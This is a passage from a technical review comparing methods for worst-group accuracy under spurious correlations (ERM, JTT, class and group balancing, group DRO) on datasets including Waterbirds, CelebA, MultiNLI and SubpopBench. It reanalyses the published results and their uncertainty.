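The four methods subsample or reweight either classes or groups. Subsampling randomly removes examples once before training, until every class (or group) is the size of the smallest one. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws from every class (or group) equally often, so that each batch is balanced on average. The two class versions work without group labels, while the two group versions need one for every training example, as group DRO does.

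Subsampling can discard a great deal. The group counts given earlier imply these training set sizes:

| Dataset | Full training set | After class subsampling | After group subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 2,226 | 224 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 48,534 | 5,548 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 205,866 | 9,126 |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 61,030 | 50,924 |

Idrissi and colleagues motivate balancing with an artificial problem that has two classes, coded −1 and +1. Each input has a core feature that always matches the class, a spurious feature that has a correlation of 0.8 with the class in training, and 1,200 noise features unrelated to the class. All of them have random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.15. They then multiply the spurious feature by 4 and the noise features by 20, and leave the core feature unchanged. In a linear model trained by gradient descent, a feature's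 scale multiplies both the gradient and the contribution to the prediction, so the influence of the spurious feature grows about 4² = 16 times as fast as that of the core feature. The core feature alone would be enough for an almost perfect classifier, because its sign is wrong only when the scatter exceeds 1/0.15 = 6.7 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹.

ERM used the spurious feature to classify the majority examples and memorized the minority examples by their noise, so it failed on new minority examples. After group subsampling, the spurious feature no longer predicted the class, and the model relied on the core feature. Group reweighting also worked, but only when training stopped at the right time. The example supports only group balancing, because class balancing doesn't change the proportion of minority examples within each class, and a spurious feature therefore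 stays predictive.

The limit on reweighting that Zhai and colleagues proved helps explain the difference between group reweighting and group subsampling. In a model that fits all its training data without regularization, reweighting examples doesn't change the solution, but removing them can. The deep networks behaved similarly. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only models with a weight decay (ℓ2 penalty) of 0.0001 and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for group subsampling.

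### Results and shares of the gap

The networks were again ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. For each method on each dataset, Idrissi and colleagues drew 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and for JTT also its two extra hyperparameters. They ran every combination five times, for 7,000 runs in all. For every method, ERM included, they chose the combination and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The results below are worst-group test accuracy, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

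| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| JTT | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
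| Group subsampling | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

Each accuracy is an average of five runs, so an approximate standard error for the share S is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{method}}^2 + S^2 s_{\text{oracle}}^2 + (1-S)^2 s_{\text{ERM}}^2}{5}}$$

where d is the width of the gap and each s is a standard deviation from the table. The shares for the three label-free methods are then:

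| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | From the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | −57% ± 60 | 6% | −1% ± 10 | 76% ± 10 | 9% |
| Class reweighting | 44% ± 19 | 38% | 4% ± 10 | 72% ± 6 | 39% |
| Class subsampling | 3% ± 30 | −194% | −26% ± 9 | −117% ± 28 | −56% |
| Width of the gap, in points | 7.2 | 1.6 | 10.4 | 8.6 | 7.0 |

The Waterbirds column has no standard errors because the gap there is no larger than its own standard error. On MultiNLI, neither JTT nor class reweighting closed a measurable part of the gap. CivilComments is the only dataset where both methods clearly closed part of it. Their results there were the same within error, as one would expect from the makeup of JTT's error set.

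Class reweighting beats JTT by 2.1 points on average, but nearly all of that gap comes from CelebA, where JTT's results varied widely between runs. On the other three datasets, the two methods are within half a point of each other. The results are therefore much better evidence that class reweighting matches JTT than that it beats JTT.

Idrissi and colleagues conclude from a significance test that all the methods without group labels perform similarly, except for class subsampling on CivilComments. That conclusion understates the gains on CivilComments, where ERM trails class reweighting by 6.2 points, more than six times the standard error of the difference.

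Group DRO was also not always the best method that uses group labels. On Waterbirds, group subsampling trained on only 224 images and scored 2 points higher, though the difference is within the error. On CivilComments, group subsampling and group reweighting both beat group DRO by about 2 points. If group reweighting replaced group DRO as the reference on CivilComments, the share of the gap closed by class reweighting would drop from 72 to 58 percent.

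### Why ERM did so much better on CelebA

ERM scored 47.2 percent on CelebA in *Just Train Twice* and 79.7 percent in the rerun. Access to group labels can't explain the difference, since Liu and colleagues also tuned ERM by worst-group validation accuracy. The higher score also didn't depend on one lucky combination of hyperparameters, since the five best ERM combinations in the rerun scored between 75.4 and 80.8 percent. All five used a weight decay of 0.1, a thousand times the usual value, and batches of 128 photos.

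Strong weight decay probably explains only part of the difference. Sagawa and colleagues used the same penalty of 0.1 on CelebA, and their ERM model's worst-group accuracy fell to 37.8 percent. Something else that affects the result must differ between the two setups, such as the learning rate, the batch size or the stopping point. Idrissi and colleagues trained for 60 passes through the data and kept the model from the pass with the best worst-group validation accuracy, on average the 40th. Selecting a model this way can raise its accuracy substantially when accuracy fluctuates between passes. In the CelebA runs of Zhai and colleagues, ERM's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.6 points from pass to pass. The best of 60 independent draws from a normal distribution with that spread would be about 20 points above the average. The true benefit is likely smaller, because successive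 passes are not independent and a peak on validation data only partly carries over to test data.

One ablation suggests that regularization helps ERM in general. With weak weight decay and no early stopping, ERM's average over the four datasets fell by 9.4 points to 64.1, not far above the average of 61.3 in *Just Train Twice*. (Choosing models by average accuracy, with no group labels in validation, lowered it even more, by 15.6 points.) But Idrissi and colleagues removed early stopping and strong weight decay together and report only the average, so we can't tell from the ablation which of them raised ERM's result on CelebA.

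The stronger baseline narrowed the average gap from 20.7 points to 7.0, while group DRO's own average changed little, from 82.0 to 80.5. JTT's average also fell, from 77.4 to 74.1. To see how much each change mattered, one can mix the averages from the two studies:

| ERM from | JTT and group DRO from | Share closed by JTT |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2021 | 78% |
| Rerun | 2021 | 46% |
| 2021 | Rerun | 67% |
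| Rerun | Rerun | 9% |

The better ERM baseline accounts for much of the fall in the share of the gap that JTT closes, but with that change alone JTT would still have closed nearly half. The rest of the fall comes from JTT's lower scores, which affect the share far more when the gap is narrow.

Those lower scores may partly reflect the hyperparameter search. On CelebA, ERM had 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 possible combinations of hyperparameters, so 50 draws could cover almost half of them. JTT also had six choices of upweighting factor and three for the length of the first training run, which makes 1,890 combinations, and 50 draws cover less than 3 percent of those. The smallest upweighting factor was 4, so the search could not choose a factor of 1, which makes JTT the same as ERM. JTT's negative share on CelebA therefore applies only to a search of 50 draws, and a longer search might have improved it.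 However, the 50 draws gave JTT more computing time, since one pass took a median of 74 minutes, compared with 39 for ERM or class reweighting.

The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men. If they are the worst group, each photo changes worst-group accuracy by 0.56 points, and the whole gap between ERM and group DRO comes to 13 photos.

### Why group DRO leads on MultiNLI

Group DRO reached 78.0 percent on MultiNLI, 8.4 points ahead of the next best method, group reweighting. Earlier work supports this result, as Sagawa and colleagues had found that group DRO had an even wider lead over sampling every group equally.

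Class balancing can't help here because the classes are already equal, but group balancing, which uses the same labels as group DRO, also gained only 1 to 2 points over ERM. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that the spurious correlation is too mild to justify so drastic a step. Only 7 percent of the sentence pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so a model must learn other features anyway. Balancing breaks the correlation completely but, in their account, does more harm than good, because subsampling discards most of the data and reweighting with early stopping has a similar effect.

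The data lost to subsampling can't be the main cause. Group subsampling left 9,126 pairs. The best group reweighting model trained for two passes, and if a pass has as many draws as there are training pairs, it drew from each of the six groups about 68,700 times. Drawing k times at random with replacement from a group of N examples yields about N(1 − e^(−k/N)) different ones. That works out to 64 percent of the largest group and about 140,000 pairs across all six. Group reweighting therefore trained on about 15 times as many different pairs as group subsampling but scored only 0.7 points higher.

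The other half of the conjecture, that equal weights are wrong for this dataset, has better support. Group balancing uses group size as a guide to difficulty, but size is a poor guide on MultiNLI. In the ERM results of Liu and colleagues, accuracy was 80.4 percent on entailment pairs with negation, the smallest group in training, compared with 77.0 percent on contradictions without negation, a group 38 times as large, and 67.9 percent on neutral pairs with negation. Group balancing weights these groups equally, while group DRO keeps moving weight to whichever has the highest loss.

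Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) provide more evidence in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. When they upweighted each MultiNLI group to the same total weight, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training, which they attribute to noisy minority examples receiving too much weight. Idrissi and colleagues' only direct evidence is one sentence pair that group DRO classified correctly and group balancing did not, and they label it as cherry-picked.

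### Why class subsampling fell below ERM

Class subsampling had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM on every dataset except CelebA, where the two were level. Idrissi and colleagues advise against using it and suggest that randomly removing examples may leave out the worst group entirely. The group sizes rule this out, because subsampling leaves the smallest class untouched and so keeps all 56 waterbirds on land, all 1,387 blond men and every toxic comment. It cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56 on average, but the chance of losing all of them is practically zero.

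*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) gives a better explanation for Waterbirds. Class subsampling does harm when the larger class contains a small minority group, because that group shrinks along with its class. In Waterbirds, landbirds on water drop from 3.8 to 2.5 percent of the training images. CelebA has no such group, since non-blond faces split almost evenly between women and men. Subsampling there raises the share of blond men from 0.9 to 2.9 percent, and it was the best class-balancing method in the paper's experiments.

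Neither explanation accounts for the result on CivilComments, where class subsampling scored 10.1 points below ERM, and the cause remains unclear. The class balance itself can't be the cause, because class reweighting produces the same balance and gained 6.2 points. A shortage of data can't be the whole cause either, because group subsampling kept fewer comments and reached 71.8 percent.

The 2.7-point loss on MultiNLI reflects the experiment more than the method, because class subsampling removes just 309 of the 206,175 pairs there and so is nearly identical to ERM. The random search is a likely source of the difference. The grid for text had 75 combinations for each of these methods, and 50 random draws miss any particular one between a third and half of the time. A difference of 2 or 3 points between two methods on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that one is better, even when the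 standard deviations over runs are small. JTT's deficit on MultiNLI and its lead on Waterbirds are both much smaller than that.

### Class balancing in long training runs

Class reweighting did well in the rerun partly because Idrissi and colleagues could stop training at the right moment. In their training curves, the worst-group accuracy of class reweighting peaked early and then declined on some datasets. Its results on CivilComments were also the most sensitive to hyperparameters of any method on any dataset, ranging from 52.6 to 68.3 percent even among the five best combinations.

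LaBonte and colleagues tested class balancing without this tuning. They fine-tuned all layers of a pretrained network, ConvNeXt-V2 for images and BERT for text, with one standard set of hyperparameters per dataset, no early stopping and three seeds. Besides class subsampling and class reweighting, they tried upweighting, which multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes. Upweighting matches reweighting on average but does not change how often an example appears.

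On CelebA and CivilComments, the datasets with the most unequal classes, reweighting and upweighting raised worst-group accuracy early in training but then lost the gain. By the end they were no better than ERM, according to the conference poster of LaBonte and colleagues. The likely cause is overfitting to the minority group within the smaller class. Over 20 passes through CelebA, class reweighting draws each blond face about 67 times and each other face about 12 times, whereas ERM draws every face 20 times. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse, which reconciles these results with the rerun. But training on CelebA ran for about three times as many steps as usual, so the collapse was more severe than it would be in a typical run.

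As a remedy, LaBonte and colleagues propose mixture balancing. It first removes part of the larger class, down to a chosen ratio, and then reweights what is left. With a ratio of 2:1 on Waterbirds, it keeps 2,226 of the 3,682 landbirds, including about 111 on water instead of the 56 that full subsampling would leave, and then draws the two classes equally often. This exposes the network to more of the larger class without repeating the smaller one as often. The best settings by worst-group validation accuracy were:

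| Dataset | Best class balancing method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Mixture, 2:1 | 81.1% |
| CelebA | Subsampling | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | Mixture, 3:1 | 77.6% |

These figures don't show what share of the gap the methods close, because LaBonte and colleagues did not train group DRO. They also scored CivilComments on four coarse groups rather than the 16 overlapping groups in *Just Train Twice*. The CelebA results suggest that tuning can matter a lot. The best class balancing method with standard hyperparameters reached 74.1 percent, while Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7 percent from ERM with no balancing, though on a different network.

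Larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable form of class balancing. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025) reports that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with mixture balancing rose from 69.2 to 81.1 percent as ConvNeXt-V2 grew from 3.4 million to 88 million parameters. That gain is more than seven times the gap between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds in the rerun.

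Even with balanced classes, the network still represents the groups differently. LaBonte and colleagues measured how widely each group's features spread in the last layer before the output, using the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. Within a class, the minority group's spread was at least as large as the majority group's, except in one seed on CelebA. This could make minority examples harder to classify, but the group with the widest spread didn't always have the lowest accuracy, and the researchers didn't test whether reducing the spread would help.

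### Later reruns and copied baselines

Hill and colleagues repeated the class balancing comparison with ResNet-50 and BERT, the networks of the original rerun, again with three seeds. Upweighting did very poorly on CelebA, where subsampling was the best choice. Group labels didn't prevent the collapse. Reweighting or upweighting to balance the groups also caused large drops on CelebA and CivilComments, whereas group subsampling held up, including on Waterbirds. Group subsampling was also stable in the 2022 results. The confirmation is not fully independent, because Hill's team overlaps with LaBonte's.

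*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) includes a separate test of JTT on another dataset, the MIMIC-IV hospital records. It uses group labels in validation for all methods. Worst-group accuracy was 72.1 percent for ERM, 71.9 for JTT and 76.2 for group DRO, with standard deviations of 0.5 or less. JTT closed none of the 4.1-point gap between ERM and group DRO, in line with its results on three of the four datasets in the 2022 rerun.

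For the four standard datasets, however, the same paper lists the 2021 figures for JTT and group DRO, and it swaps group DRO's results on MultiNLI and CivilComments. The swap makes JTT appear to beat group DRO by 2.7 points on MultiNLI, but in the original table JTT trails by 5.1. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also takes all its group DRO figures from earlier papers. Copying only the group DRO scores does little harm, because group DRO's average hardly changed between 2021 and the rerun. Copying the 2021 ERM score for CelebA as well would add 32.5 points to any new method's apparent gain over ERM on that dataset.

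## Twelve datasets and four kinds of shift

The evidence so far comes mostly from four datasets, where class balancing tended to help if one class was rare. Yang and colleagues built a broader test, SubpopBench, with 20 algorithms and 12 datasets whose training data are skewed in different ways, and trained over 10,000 models. Class balancing beats JTT in their published averages, but those averages seem to mix different measures, so the results for single datasets are more informative. A method that uses only class counts closed the whole gap between ERM and group DRO on three datasets and little or none of it on four others.

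### How the four shifts differ

Yang and colleagues treat each input x as a combination of core features, which determine the class, and an attribute a. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of class y into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which they assume is the same in training and testing. The second is above 1 when the attribute is more common in class y than in other classes, and the third is the share of the data in class y. Each of their four shifts distorts the second or third factor.

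In a spurious correlation, an attribute is much more common in one class than overall, but only in the training data. For example, in MetaShift, a set of pet photos, the cats are mostly indoors and the dogs are mostly outdoors.

Attribute imbalance means that one attribute value is much rarer than another within a class. In MultiNLI, for instance, few training examples contain negation words.

With class imbalance, one class is much rarer than another. MIMICNotes contains notes on hospital patients, about 10 percent of whom died.

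The last shift, attribute generalization, involves attributes that are missing from the training data for some classes. NICO++ has photos of 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as grass, water and dim light. If a combination of object and setting had fewer than 75 photos, Yang and colleagues removed it from the training set and kept it for validation and testing.

Waterbirds has the first three shifts at once. Among training images with a land background, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3,498 to 56, or about 62 to 1. This ratio is the product of two factors. Landbirds are 3.3 times as common as waterbirds overall, and a landbird is 18.9 times as likely as a waterbird to appear on land. Class balancing removes only the first factor. In a dataset whose attribute is unrelated to the class, the second factor is close to 1, so class balancing removes nearly all of the skew.

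Besides Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, the benchmark includes these eight datasets:

| Dataset | Classes | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Cat, dog | Indoors or outdoors | 2,276 | 196 |
| NICO++ | 60 kinds of object | Six settings | 62,657 | 0 |
| ImageNetBG | 9 kinds of object | Background (no labels) | 183,006 | unknown |
| Living17 | 17 kinds of living thing | Subtype (no labels) | 39,780 | unknown |
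| MIMICNotes | Patient died or survived | Sex | 16,149 | 676 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray with or without a finding | Race and sex | 303,591 | 7,846 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray with or without a finding | Race and sex | 167,093 | 506 |
| CXRMultisite | Pneumonia or not | Hospital | 338,134 | 574 |

The networks were again ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, with a small three-layer network for MIMICNotes. For every algorithm, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of hyperparameters, then ran the best with three seeds. The search covered learning rate and batch size but, according to their list of settings, not weight decay. This matters because strong weight decay had made a large difference in the earlier studies.

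### Averages without any group labels

The main results are for the case with no group labels at all, in which Yang and colleagues chose models by worst-class accuracy. The first column below gives the published averages over all 12 datasets. The second leaves out three datasets with questionable figures.

| Method | 12 datasets | 9 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.9 | 62.3 |
| JTT | 60.1 | 61.2 |
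| CVaR DRO | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| LfF | 52.9 | 52.7 |
| Class resampling | 64.3 | 67.0 |
| Class reweighting | 63.6 | 65.6 |
| Classifier retraining, resampled | 66.1 | 68.5 |
| Classifier retraining, reweighted | 65.4 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO over classes | 64.5 | 66.6 |

Classifier retraining trains the whole network with ERM, then retrains only the last layer on balanced classes. A related method, DFR, averaged 66.2 over the 12 datasets.

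The three questionable columns are MIMICNotes, CXRMultisite and Living17. The benchmark's summary of results with full group labels lists ERM at 83.1, 50.1 and 28.2 percent on these datasets, but the detailed tables for that setting give worst-group accuracies of only 18.7, 0.0 and 8.7 percent. The 28.2 for Living17 is ERM's average accuracy. The label-free results probably have the same problem, because they list ERM at 80.4, 50.1 and 27.7 percent, far above its worst-group accuracy even when Yang and colleagues selected its models on test data. Without these three datasets, JTT goes from slightly ahead of ERM to 1.1 points behind.

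The last row is group DRO run over classes, not the oracle. It is effectively another form of class balancing and performs like one. If it were mistaken for the oracle, the gap to ERM would appear to be only 4.6 points, and class resampling would appear to close 96 percent of it. On CelebA, group DRO over classes reached 68.3 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for group DRO with true group labels.

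Class resampling's advantage over ERM came entirely from two datasets, CelebA (16.5 points) and CheXpert (32.6 points). On the other seven, it averaged 0.9 points worse than ERM. Classifier retraining was more consistent, with an average gain of 1.6 points on those seven, mostly from Waterbirds and CivilComments.

### The gap to group DRO on each dataset

Measuring the gap requires the results that Yang and colleagues obtained with group labels in both training and validation. For these results, they chose each model by its worst-group accuracy on the test set. This inflates the scores of all methods, including ERM, so the scores are closer to the best each method can do than to what an engineer should expect.

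In this setting, resampling and reweighting balance groups instead of classes, so they can't substitute for class balancing, but balanced softmax can. During training, it adds the logarithm of each class's training count to the network's score for that class. It drops this correction at test time, which removes the advantage that common classes would otherwise get from their larger counts. Balanced softmax uses only class counts, and its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 83.3 percent both with and without group labels for the training data.

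In the table, SC stands for spurious correlation, AI for attribute imbalance, CI for class imbalance and AG for attribute generalization. Yang and colleagues assigned these shifts to the datasets, and the accuracies come from the detailed tables for each dataset.

| Dataset | Shifts | ERM | JTT | Balanced softmax | Group DRO | Gap | Share, JTT | Share, balanced softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
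| Waterbirds | SC, AI, CI | 69.1 | 72.0 | 74.1 | 78.6 | 9.5 | 31% | 53% |
| CelebA | SC, CI | 62.6 | 70.0 | 83.3 | 89.0 | 26.4 | 28% | 78% |
| MetaShift | SC | 82.6 | 83.6 | 83.1 | 85.6 | 3.0 | 33% | 17% |
| CXRMultisite | SC, AI, CI | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 0% | 3% |
| MultiNLI | AI | 66.8 | 69.1 | 66.9 | 76.0 | 9.2 | 25% | 1% |
| MIMIC-CXR | AI | 68.9 | 67.3 | 68.4 | 74.4 | 5.5 | −29% | −9% |
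| CivilComments | AI, CI | 63.7 | 64.3 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 6.9 | 9% | 109% |
| CheXpert | AI, CI | 50.2 | 61.3 | 75.4 | 74.5 | 24.3 | 46% | 104% |
| MIMICNotes | CI | 18.7 | 65.9 | 73.1 | 72.6 | 53.9 | 88% | 101% |
| NICO++ | AI, CI, AG | 37.6 | 40.0 | 40.4 | 37.8 | 0.2 | – | – |
| ImageNetBG | AG | 81.0 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 78.2 | −2.8 | – | – |
| Living17 | AG | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 1.0 | – | – |

Over the first nine datasets, JTT gained 45 percent of the available points and balanced softmax gained 72 percent. MIMICNotes accounts for a third of those points. Without it, JTT gained 23 percent and balanced softmax 57 percent. On the four standard datasets, JTT gained 25 percent and balanced softmax 64 percent. The rerun by Idrissi and colleagues found smaller gains, 9 percent for JTT and 39 percent for class reweighting, but in the same order.

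The shares for single datasets are less certain. JTT's accuracy on CelebA had a standard deviation of 10.2 points over three runs, so its 28 percent share has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. On Waterbirds, ERM was the unstable method, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and JTT's share has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Balanced softmax's 78 percent share on CelebA is much more certain, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

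JTT's search range on CelebA may also have been unsuitable. The shortest first training run it allowed was a fifth of the 30,000 steps with 64 photos per step, or 2.4 passes through the data. Liu and colleagues got their best result after one pass. A longer first run leaves fewer misclassified photos for JTT to upweight.

CVaR DRO and LfF scored 75.5 and 75.2 percent on Waterbirds, both better than JTT, whereas *Just Train Twice* reported JTT ahead of both. Neither was reliable elsewhere. CVaR DRO fell below ERM on MultiNLI, and LfF scored 13.7 percent on CheXpert, where its average accuracy was only 22.3 percent.

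Class balancing kept its advantage when Yang and colleagues tuned the methods on validation data with group labels, as most studies of label-free methods do, so choosing the models on test data doesn't explain it. Class reweighting reached 81.5 percent on CelebA and 69.9 on CivilComments, while JTT reached 66.0 and 64.3. The two were within 1.5 points of each other on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and MetaShift.

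### A weak oracle and a variable baseline

Group DRO is a weak oracle on Waterbirds in this benchmark. Its 78.6 percent is well below the 91.4 reported by Sagawa and colleagues and the 87.1 reported by Idrissi and colleagues. A likely reason is that the search did not include strong weight decay. Group reweighting used the same labels and reached 86.9 percent. If group reweighting is the reference instead, the gap grows from 9.5 to 17.8 points, the share that JTT closes falls from 31 to 16 percent, and the share that balanced softmax closes falls from 53 to 28 percent. Changing the reference makes little difference on CelebA, where group reweighting reached 89.7 percent and group DRO 89.0.

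The ERM baseline depends on what the network learned before these experiments. Yang and colleagues compared versions of an image transformer that had gone through supervised pretraining on ever larger photo collections, and measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds:

| Pretraining data | ERM | JTT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, 1.2 million photos | 51.2 | 52.6 |
| ImageNet-21K, 14 million photos | 69.9 | 73.8 |
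| SWAG, 3.6 billion photos | 82.7 | 81.2 |

Changing the pretraining data raised ERM by 31.5 points, while JTT never led ERM by more than 3.9. On CivilComments, without group labels, JTT was 4.0 points better than ERM with BERT but 3.0 points worse with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but more pretraining text. These comparisons have no error bars, so the differences of a few points are weak evidence, unlike the large effect of pretraining.

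### When class balancing closes the gap

Two of the X-ray datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, have the same classes and attributes. In CheXpert, the rarer class makes up about 10 percent of the images, and balanced softmax closed the whole gap of 24.3 points. In MIMIC-CXR, the classes are split roughly 60 to 40, the gap was only 5.5 points, and neither balanced softmax nor JTT closed any of it. The hospitals and patients also differ, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but MultiNLI follows the same pattern. Its classes are equal in size, and balanced softmax stayed level with ERM while group DRO gained 9.2 points.

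Yang and colleagues conclude that current algorithms bring little improvement under attribute imbalance. That holds for their main results, where no algorithm had group labels. With labels, group DRO clearly improved on ERM on both MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, so label-free methods still leave a gap under this kind of shift.

In MIMICNotes, sex is almost unrelated to whether a patient died, so the worst group is the patients who died, of whichever sex the model classifies slightly less accurately. ERM had an average accuracy of 91.1 percent but identified fewer than one in five deaths in its worst group. Group DRO raised that share to 72.6 percent and balanced softmax to 73.1 percent.

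Both methods changed the level of risk at which the model predicts death, but neither made it better at telling the two classes apart. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, was 85.3 percent for ERM, 85.0 for group DRO and 85.4 for balanced softmax. Lowering the ERM model's cutoff could probably have gained most of the 53.9 points, without retraining or group labels.

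The lower cutoff reduced precision. When ERM predicted that a patient would die, it was right 63.1 percent of the time, compared with 25.7 percent for group DRO, which therefore raised about three false alarms for every correct warning. Yang and colleagues found more generally that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their least precise class, and their predicted probabilities were less accurate. A method that matches the oracle in worst-group accuracy may still be unsuitable for a hospital where false alarms must be kept rare.

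CXRMultisite illustrates the limits of class balancing. In the version Yang and colleagues used, 90 percent of the pneumonia X-rays come from one hospital and 90 percent of the healthy X-rays come from another. Fewer than 2 percent of the images show pneumonia. ERM labeled essentially every image as healthy, so its average accuracy was 98.3 percent and its worst-group accuracy was zero.

Balanced softmax reached 90.0 percent accuracy averaged over the classes, 50.4 percent averaged over the groups and 0.5 percent on the worst group. A model that ignored the lungs and diagnosed pneumonia only when an image came from the first hospital would score almost the same. It would be right for 90 percent of each class, but always right in two of the four groups and always wrong in the other two, for a group average of 50 percent. Balanced softmax had evidently corrected for the rarity of pneumonia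 but relied on the hospital to make its predictions.

Group labels helped on CXRMultisite, but not reliably. Even with true group labels, group DRO reached 19.3 percent with a standard deviation of 13.7, and its average accuracy fell to 84.0 percent, so the classifier was still far from usable.

### Shifts with no gap to close

On the three datasets with unseen attributes, the oracle gained almost nothing over ERM, so the share of the gap closed is meaningless. On NICO++, for example, the oracle beat ERM by 0.2 points and JTT beat it by 2.4, which would count as closing 1,200 percent of the gap.

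Group DRO weights each group's training loss, which explains the result on NICO++. Some groups there have no training photos, so they have no loss to weight. Group labels can help only with groups that appear in the training set. The worst-group score is also coarse because each group has about 50 test photos, so one photo changes a group's accuracy by 2 points.

On ImageNetBG and Living17, group DRO isn't really an oracle, because neither dataset has attribute labels. ImageNetBG tests models on objects with replaced backgrounds, and Living17 tests them on subtypes of each class that were absent from training. Group DRO could only use the classes as groups, and these are equally common within each dataset. Its deficit of 2.8 points on ImageNetBG therefore doesn't measure the value of true group labels.

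When label-free methods fail under attribute imbalance, better guesses about group membership might therefore help. With unseen attributes, though, even perfect labels for the training examples would leave out the groups that matter.

### Balanced features or a balanced classifier

Classifier retraining had the best averages of the class balancing methods, which raises the question of where in the network balancing has its effect. Yang and colleagues divided each network into a feature extractor, comprising everything before the last layer, and a classifier, the last layer itself. They trained each part in three ways: ordinary sampling, balanced sampling and reweighting. Holding the treatment of one part fixed while changing the other gave these average changes in worst-group accuracy, in points relative to ERM:

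| Shift | Balanced features | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlations and class imbalance, balancing the classifier was enough. Apparently, ERM had learned features that distinguish the classes but combined them badly in the last layer. This agrees with the MIMICNotes results, where ERM ranked patients as well as group DRO did and only the cutoff was wrong.

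For attribute imbalance, the features seemed to matter more, and Yang and colleagues infer that ordinary features are good enough only for certain shifts. But the gain was only 1.1 points, with no error bars. They also presumably balanced over classes, because the benchmark's default setting provides no group labels. Equalizing the classes doesn't make a rare attribute more common, so the test is weak evidence of what balancing over groups would do to the features. Some of these averages may also include the questionable columns for MIMICNotes and CXRMultisite.

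### Shifts inside a minority group

All the comparisons above assume that each group looks the same in training and testing, and that only its share of the data changes. This is a strong assumption for a small group. The 56 training images of waterbirds on land can hardly cover every waterbird species. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested how group DRO with true labels performs when the makeup of one minority group changes.

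They altered three datasets. In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and wore glasses in testing. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. Colored MNIST contains red and green handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, and they rotated the test images of one minority group by 90 degrees. The table below shows worst-group accuracy over three runs, with their own method, hierarchical DRO, in the last column.

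| Dataset | Group DRO, no shift | Group DRO, shifted group | Hierarchical DRO, shifted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 59.8 ± 3.2 | 72.1 ± 2.0 |
| Waterbirds, corrected labels without shift | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 93.7 ± 0.2 |
| Colored MNIST | 73.1 ± 0.3 | 65.9 ± 8.2 | 71.8 ± 2.8 |

The 29.5-point drop on CelebA is larger than the gap between ERM and group DRO on that dataset in SubpopBench. Average accuracy hardly moved, from 92.6 to 92.4 percent, because blond men make up so little of the data. The drop may have two causes, because leaving out the men with glasses made the test photos unfamiliar and also made the training group smaller and less varied.

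The evidence from the other two datasets is weaker. On Colored MNIST, group DRO's results varied so much that the drop of 7.2 points is only about one and a half times its standard error. On Waterbirds, the shift lowered group DRO's score by 2.4 points, from 94.1 percent, after Jo and colleagues corrected the labels of three landbird species that the dataset labels as waterbirds. Group DRO had scored only 90.6 percent on the original dataset, which made the shift seem to help, and Jo and colleagues attribute this to the wrong labels.

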